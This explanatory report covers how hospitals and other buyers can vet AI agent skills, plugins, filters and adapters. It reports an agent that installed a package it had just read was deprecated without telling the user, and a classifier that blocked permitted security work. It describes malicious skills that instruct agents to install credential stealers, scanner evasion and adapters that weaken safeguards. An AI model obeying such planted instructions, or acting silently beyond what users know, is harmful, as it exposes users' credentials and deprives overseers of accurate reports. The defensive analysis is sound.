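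The filter discussed earlier wrongly flags 5,000 requests in a million. If it refuses them, 5,000 people get no answer. If a weaker model answers them instead and fails on seven more in every hundred than the stronger one would, about 350 people are worse off. That is a large reduction, but rerouting works only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. It would not help a hospital prevent wrong drug doses, for example, because the weaker model knows less about drugs.

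### Lifting the restrictions for verified users

Developers can also check who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. These two levels are open only to organisations. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden at every level.

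The programme shifts part of the burden from the filter to applicants. Individuals must show government identification, and organisations must meet security requirements that include replacing access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made the Red Team wait longer. Applicants need separate approval to do security work for customers, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked.

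In the techtipsy post, an engineer objected to the wait, the identity check and the rules on keeping data. Anthropic tells users that they can review code and patch known issues without the programme, so by its own account he shouldn't have needed it. The classifier blocked work that Anthropic meant to allow, and verifying users doesn't fix that error.

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic has started a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Large laboratories can probably handle the paperwork, but a student or a small clinic may not qualify and would then have to keep using the standard filter.

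## Can a buyer check a module before installing it?

A hospital that wants a skill from a public marketplace needs to know whether the skill does what its description claims, whether it does anything else, and whether the installed copy is the one that was tested. A skill could convert opioid doses correctly and also copy passwords. Its instructions could also change after it passes every test.

Many buyers choose modules by popularity instead. Wang and colleagues note that skills.sh ranks skills by usage but warns that it can't guarantee the quality or security of every skill it lists.

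### Does the skill do what it claims?

Wang and colleagues run a public service called SkillTester, which gives each skill one score for usefulness and another for security. To measure usefulness, they compare the claims in a skill's main file with what its scripts do, then write tasks that cover both ordinary uses and awkward cases. Each task gets one paired test and earns between 0 and 100 points:

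- 0 if the agent fails with the skill or never opens it
- 100 if the agent succeeds with the skill and fails without it
- 50 if the agent succeeds both ways at the same cost, with more points if the skill saves tokens or time and as few as 20 if it wastes them

The usefulness score, an average over all tasks, doesn't distinguish a skill that fails to help from one that does damage, because both score 0 on a task the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent passes eight of ten tasks without any skill. A skill that the agent opens every time but that changes nothing scores 8 × 50 = 400 points, an average of 40. Another skill fixes the two failures but breaks four of the other tasks. If costs are equal, it also averages 40, from 2 × 100 + 4 × 50 = 400 points, although the agent now passes only six tasks. A buyer should therefore ask for each task's results with and without the skill. Each task runs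 only once per condition, so luck can change the score of a skill with few tasks.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rate skills on nine qualities in *SkillCT*, such as how complete the instructions are, whether four models plan the same steps from them, and how the agent handles requests outside the skill's purpose. They assessed 4,098 public skills in full. To rate a new skill without running it, they compute three of the scores from its text and estimate the other six from the eight assessed skills with the most similar wording.

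Estimating a skill's scores from its wording is cheaper than scoring it in full, but the estimates are rough. In a test on 820 skills, the correlation between estimated and full scores ranged from 0.25 for agreement between models to 0.67 for handling requests outside the skill's purpose, where 1 would be perfect. Similar wording is also a poor reason to trust a skill, because an attacker could copy a good one, add one harmful line and get nearly the same scores. None of the nine qualities scored is meant to reveal hidden malicious behaviour.

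Some of the full scores also differ from human judgment. One score counts the words shared by a skill's description and its instructions, and it averaged 0.57 across 140 skills. Three people rated the same skills 0.92 on average because they judged whether the description conveyed the task. They were much stricter about limits, giving 0.55 compared with 0.92 in the full assessment, because they marked skills down for not stating their limits. In tests, agents often refused unsuitable requests even when the skill didn't state its limits.

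SkillCT scores seem useful to people who write skills. When Sun and colleagues revised skills to raise these scores, the average success rate rose from 89.6% to 96.0%, and agents needed about a fifth fewer steps. The experiment only compared old and revised versions of the skills, so a hospital would still need its own paired test to measure how much either version improves on having no skill.

### What a filter's maker can show

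Buyers can make a first comparison of filters on public benchmarks, though a filter may have seen the prompts in training.

The UK's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards in early 2025. A developer following them states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans further assessments after release, and justifies its conclusion. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier about each of these steps. The principles are voluntary, and because they concern the misuse of advanced AI systems, an assessment that follows them may not cover ordinary mistakes such as refusing to answer a pharmacist's question.

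The hospital can measure those mistakes with its own past questions, once staff have confirmed that the questions are harmless. If a filter flags none of 300 such questions, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate on questions like these is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 questions with no flags. Few departments have that many, so for very low rates a buyer has to rely on the maker's figures or on its own records after installation.

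### Skills that do something else

An installed skill can usually do whatever the agent can do. Red Hat (2026) warns that coding-agent plugins, which can bundle skills, commands, scripts and MCP servers, run without isolation and inherit all the user's permissions. A skill in a plugin may also invoke a command that runs a script that contacts a server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

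Attackers began to exploit this soon after marketplaces opened. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed more than 300 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace. The skills contained instructions for agents to install a program that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and presented the installation as routine setup. The article doesn't identify who counted the skills.

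TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers on skills.sh copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install them, and only then added instructions to steal credentials. The security company Zenity Labs, which found the campaign, counted 1.7 million installs for a single family of these skills. Installs are a poor measure of victims because one person or automated system can install a skill many times, and Zenity couldn't say how many people were affected. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but people who had already installed them have to delete their own copies.

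Nobody has a reliable figure for how common malicious skills are. In February 2026, the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. It reported that 1,467 had at least one security flaw, that 534 had a critical one, and that its staff had confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. If each payload was in a different skill, about 1.9% of the skills were malicious. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a later analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%. More than half of those came from one attacker, so a single campaign can change the rate greatly. The two studies may also have used different collections and standards for calling a skill malicious. Both figures count only confirmed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

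SkillTester's security score comes from controlled tests of whether the agent behaves unsafely with the skill, goes beyond the access that the skill needs, or mishandles sensitive data. A skill gets the label "Pass" for a score of 100, "Caution" for 80 or more, and "Risky" for anything lower. Because the score is an average, it can hide a serious weakness. If the three groups of tests count equally, a skill that passes every test in two groups but only 40% of those on sensitive data scores 80 and gets "Caution". A hospital should reject that skill, so it should look at the score for each group. Wang and colleagues say that their tests are not an exhaustive certification.

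### Running a skill to see what it does

Many organisations rely on scanners that read a skill's files before installation. But when researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised malicious skills, every scanner they tested missed them most of the time.

The same team built an alternative called SkillDetonate, which has an agent run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. SkillDetonate records programs' requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. When something reads sensitive data, SkillDetonate marks that data and follows it through files, programs, network connections and the text the agent reads. If the skill produces new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate gives those to the agent too, so that it can observe later stages of an attack.

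This works because an attacker can easily reword a skill's instructions, but to steal a password, the skill still has to get something to read the password and send it somewhere.

Help Net Security reports that SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks that researchers had inserted into skills and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of real malicious skills, which is probably the better guide for a buyer.

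As with filters, flags are less reliable when harmful items are rare. If SkillDetonate catches 87% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, a little under half of its flags are right when 1.9% of skills are malicious, as in Snyk's sample, and only about one in 16 is right when 0.16% are. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to read the skill closely. If nobody has time, the hospital could choose another skill.

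A pass is more useful. Suppose the hospital picks fifty skills at random from a marketplace where 1.9% are malicious. Without a check, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 62%. If the hospital installs only skills that pass, the chance falls to about 12%. If only 0.16% of the marketplace's skills are malicious, it falls from about 8% to 1%. These figures assume that the skills are independent, which isn't true of skills from the same author.

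Each check takes about two and a half minutes, so fifty checks would take about two hours. A marketplace with 100 machines could also check all 767,430 skills that Li and colleagues could download. This would take about two weeks, and after that the marketplace would need to check only new and changed skills.

SkillDetonate's main weakness is that it records only what the agent does during the test. If the agent ignores a malicious instruction, there is nothing to record, even though the same agent might follow that instruction on another day. This was the most common reason the method missed real malicious skills. It also can't detect bad advice. A skill with an error in its dose table makes no suspicious request to the operating system, so the hospital needs a pharmacist to check the table.

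### Judging an adapter from its weights

An adapter can make a model more harmful without accessing files or the network, so a sandbox wouldn't reveal it. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tried to judge adapters from their weights alone.

An adapter's correction to a weight matrix, BA, can be split into a few simple patterns, each with a strength and a direction. The calculation is called singular value decomposition:

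BA = UΣVᵀ

Here Σ contains the strengths, and U and V the directions. Paul made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and calculated these patterns for two matrices in each of its 28 layers. He compared the directions with those of an average harmless adapter and trained a simple classifier on the results.

Ten of the adapters were harmless ones that Paul trained to imitate good answers. He made 14 others by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Eight of these learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. He made ten more without training, by calculating a direction that should change the model's behaviour and writing it straight into the adapter. The last four came from an earlier trial.

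The classifier separated every pair of groups perfectly, but the test used only two to five adapters of each kind. Also, all the harmless adapters were trained by imitation and none with DPO, so the classifier could have distinguished them from harmful ones just by recognising the training method.

Its ability to distinguish the two DPO groups is better evidence, since Paul made both in the same way. But he trained each of those adapters on 200 examples with the same random seed, so the adapters within a group probably differed in little except training time. A slight variant of a known adapter is much easier to recognise than a harmful adapter that someone else trained on different data.

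Paul also trained a classifier on only the DPO and harmless adapters, then tested it on the adapters he had written directly. It failed completely, rating all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. The directly written adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they may not represent working adapters made by other methods. Still, Paul concludes that a classifier trained on one method is reliable only for adapters made by that method. Buyers usually have to rely on the maker to tell them which method was used.

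The adapters' weights only partly predicted how the models behaved. On average, models complied with 26.6% of harmful requests when their adapters were trained to favour harmful answers, 15.3% when they were trained to favour unhelpful answers, and 11.2% with the harmless adapters. The classifier flagged both the harmful-answer and unhelpful-answer adapters as abnormal, even though models with the latter complied only slightly more often than those with harmless adapters. The hospital could therefore use a flag to identify an unusual adapter, but not to determine whether it does any harm.

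Such a method doesn't require running the model, so a marketplace could use it to choose which uploads to test first. A clean result shouldn't replace behavioural tests until someone has tried the method on many adapters from different makers, including harmless ones trained with DPO.

### Why the installed copy may differ from the checked one

A buyer can read every file in a skill and still not know what instructions the agent will receive later, because those instructions can change while the files stay the same. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company AIR published a skill that sent agents to a web page for further instructions. AIR could rewrite the page at any time. Scanners, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents and that the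 experiment collected only users' email addresses.

An update can change the files themselves, as happened with the copied skills on skills.sh. This can happen even if the original author is honest, because someone else can take over a skill from its maintainer. AIR also reports finding 925 such skills in use, affecting 134,000 agents by its count. The company sells protection against such attacks, so independent researchers should check these numbers.

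The standard defence is to pin a module to one version. Git, which stores most of these modules, identifies each version by a hash, a string calculated from its contents, so in practice any change to the files gives a different hash. If a reviewer approves one version and the marketplace records its hash, everyone who installs the module should get exactly the files the reviewer read.

On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four leading coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository (the store that holds its files) could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that everything was in order. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so once the marketplace listed a new version, the replacement code could also reach plugins that people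 had already installed.

AIR had told the makers in June, and they responded very differently:

| Agent | Maker's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix found by late September |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned; Google advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

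IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its own platform blocks the attack. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins stored elsewhere. Until there is a fix, a company that uses Copilot could reduce the risk by allowing only plugins stored on GitHub. That wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, whose flaw was slightly different. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) notes that Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack relied on. Its users avoid this flaw, but they need another way to make sure a plugin hasn't changed.

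Buyers could easily have missed the fix in Claude Code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes listed nine changes but did not mention the fix. None of the four makers appears to have published a security advisory, and by September 18 the flaw had no number in the public catalogue that many companies use to track vulnerabilities. An administrator who installs only updates marked as security fixes might have skipped this one.

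Sometimes nobody checks a module before it is installed, because an agent chose it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which developers asked an agent to set up a tool and it installed an abandoned MCP server. The security company Glow Labs found that in 98% of these sessions, the agent had apparently supplied the old name from its training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions that involved abandoned servers, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

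The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in servers of this kind. The maintainers don't intend to fix them, though Glow Labs knew of no attacks that used them. Pinning would make this problem worse, since it would keep the hospital on a version with known flaws.

### Signatures, private copies and permissions

A digital signature lets a buyer confirm where a module came from. The maker calculates a hash of the module and signs it with a secret key. The buyer's software calculates the hash of its copy and uses the maker's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If anyone has changed the module, the check fails.

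A signature proves that whoever holds the key approved these exact files, but not that the files are safe, since a malicious author can sign a malicious skill. It would help against the takeovers that AIR describes if the maker keeps the key out of reach of a thief who has access to the repository. It wouldn't help with instructions that the agent fetches from a web page, because the signature covers only the page's address.

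The hospital can get similar protection without waiting for makers to sign anything. It can save the version it tested on its own server, record the hash, and have every agent install from there. It should reject skills that fetch instructions from outside, or save those instructions with the skill. It also has to turn off automatic updates for modules and repeat its tests before accepting a new version. It should leave automatic updates on for the harness, because Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the pinning flaw by updating the harness.

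Administrators are also getting more control over what staff and their agents can install. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets companies require Copilot's skills, MCP servers and other additions to come through plugins. Staff would then have one route for additions instead of several, which makes an approved list easier to enforce but doesn't make the plugins on it any safer.

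Of these measures, only permission limits still help when every check has failed. Trent recommends running agents in a container (an isolated part of a computer) with reduced permissions and no direct access to long-lived passwords. A skill that converts opioid doses, for example, needs no access to email or the internet.

In most current harnesses, though, the limits apply to the whole agent. When one agent has fifty skills, the dose converter gets the permissions that the most demanding skill needs. The hospital can avoid this by dividing the jobs among several agents, but this takes more setup, and the agents have to pass information to each other.

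### Who has to test a module by law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rule of thumb for when someone who modifies a model, such as the maker of an adapter, becomes the provider of the modified model. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The provider's duties then cover only the modification.

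Adapters come nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training an adapter costs no more per token than this, because the text passes through the same model and the software skips some of the work for the frozen weights. The number of weights therefore cancels out:

adapter compute ÷ original compute ≤ adapter tokens ÷ original tokens

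Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital trains an adapter on 20,000 clinical notes of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. This uses at most 0.0002% of the original training compute. To reach a third of the original compute, the hospital would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

If an adapter's maker can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount. For most models this is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²). Training the hospital's adapter would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a twenty-thousandth of that. The fixed amount is a hundred times higher for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Adding a filter, tool or skill uses none of the compute that the rule counts.

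The compute used to change a model is a reasonable measure of the work involved but a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Paul cites earlier research in which as few as ten harmful training examples weakened a model's safeguards. A maker could sell an adapter that weakens safeguards in this way without becoming a provider under the compute rule of thumb.

A buyer can also take on legal duties through how it uses a module. The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, including systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. If the hospital used a skill to turn a general-purpose assistant into such a system, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the Act's testing requirements, even though it had trained nothing. The Act also requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the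 information and technical access it needs. However, the Act exempts most components published under free and open-source licences, which would include many skills on public marketplaces.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. A company that only sells a skill, a tool server or a small filter hasn't trained such a model, so the law doesn't apply to it. The law is less clear about adapters. It adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training, so the maker of an adapter for a very large model might count as a developer of that model.

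Laws on particular uses of AI can cover a module indirectly. New York City, for example, requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them. If such a tool includes a skill that scores applicants, the audit should pick up the skill's effect on the results. But only the employer has to arrange the audit, and the skill's author doesn't have to test anything. States and other cities are passing their own AI laws, so a buyer has to check the rules wherever it operates.

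A buyer who pays for a module can use the contract to cover much of what the law leaves out. The hospital could require paired test results for its own model and harness, the hash of the tested version, and notice before any change. Nobody signs a contract for a free marketplace skill, so if the hospital doesn't test it, there may be no one else with a duty to.
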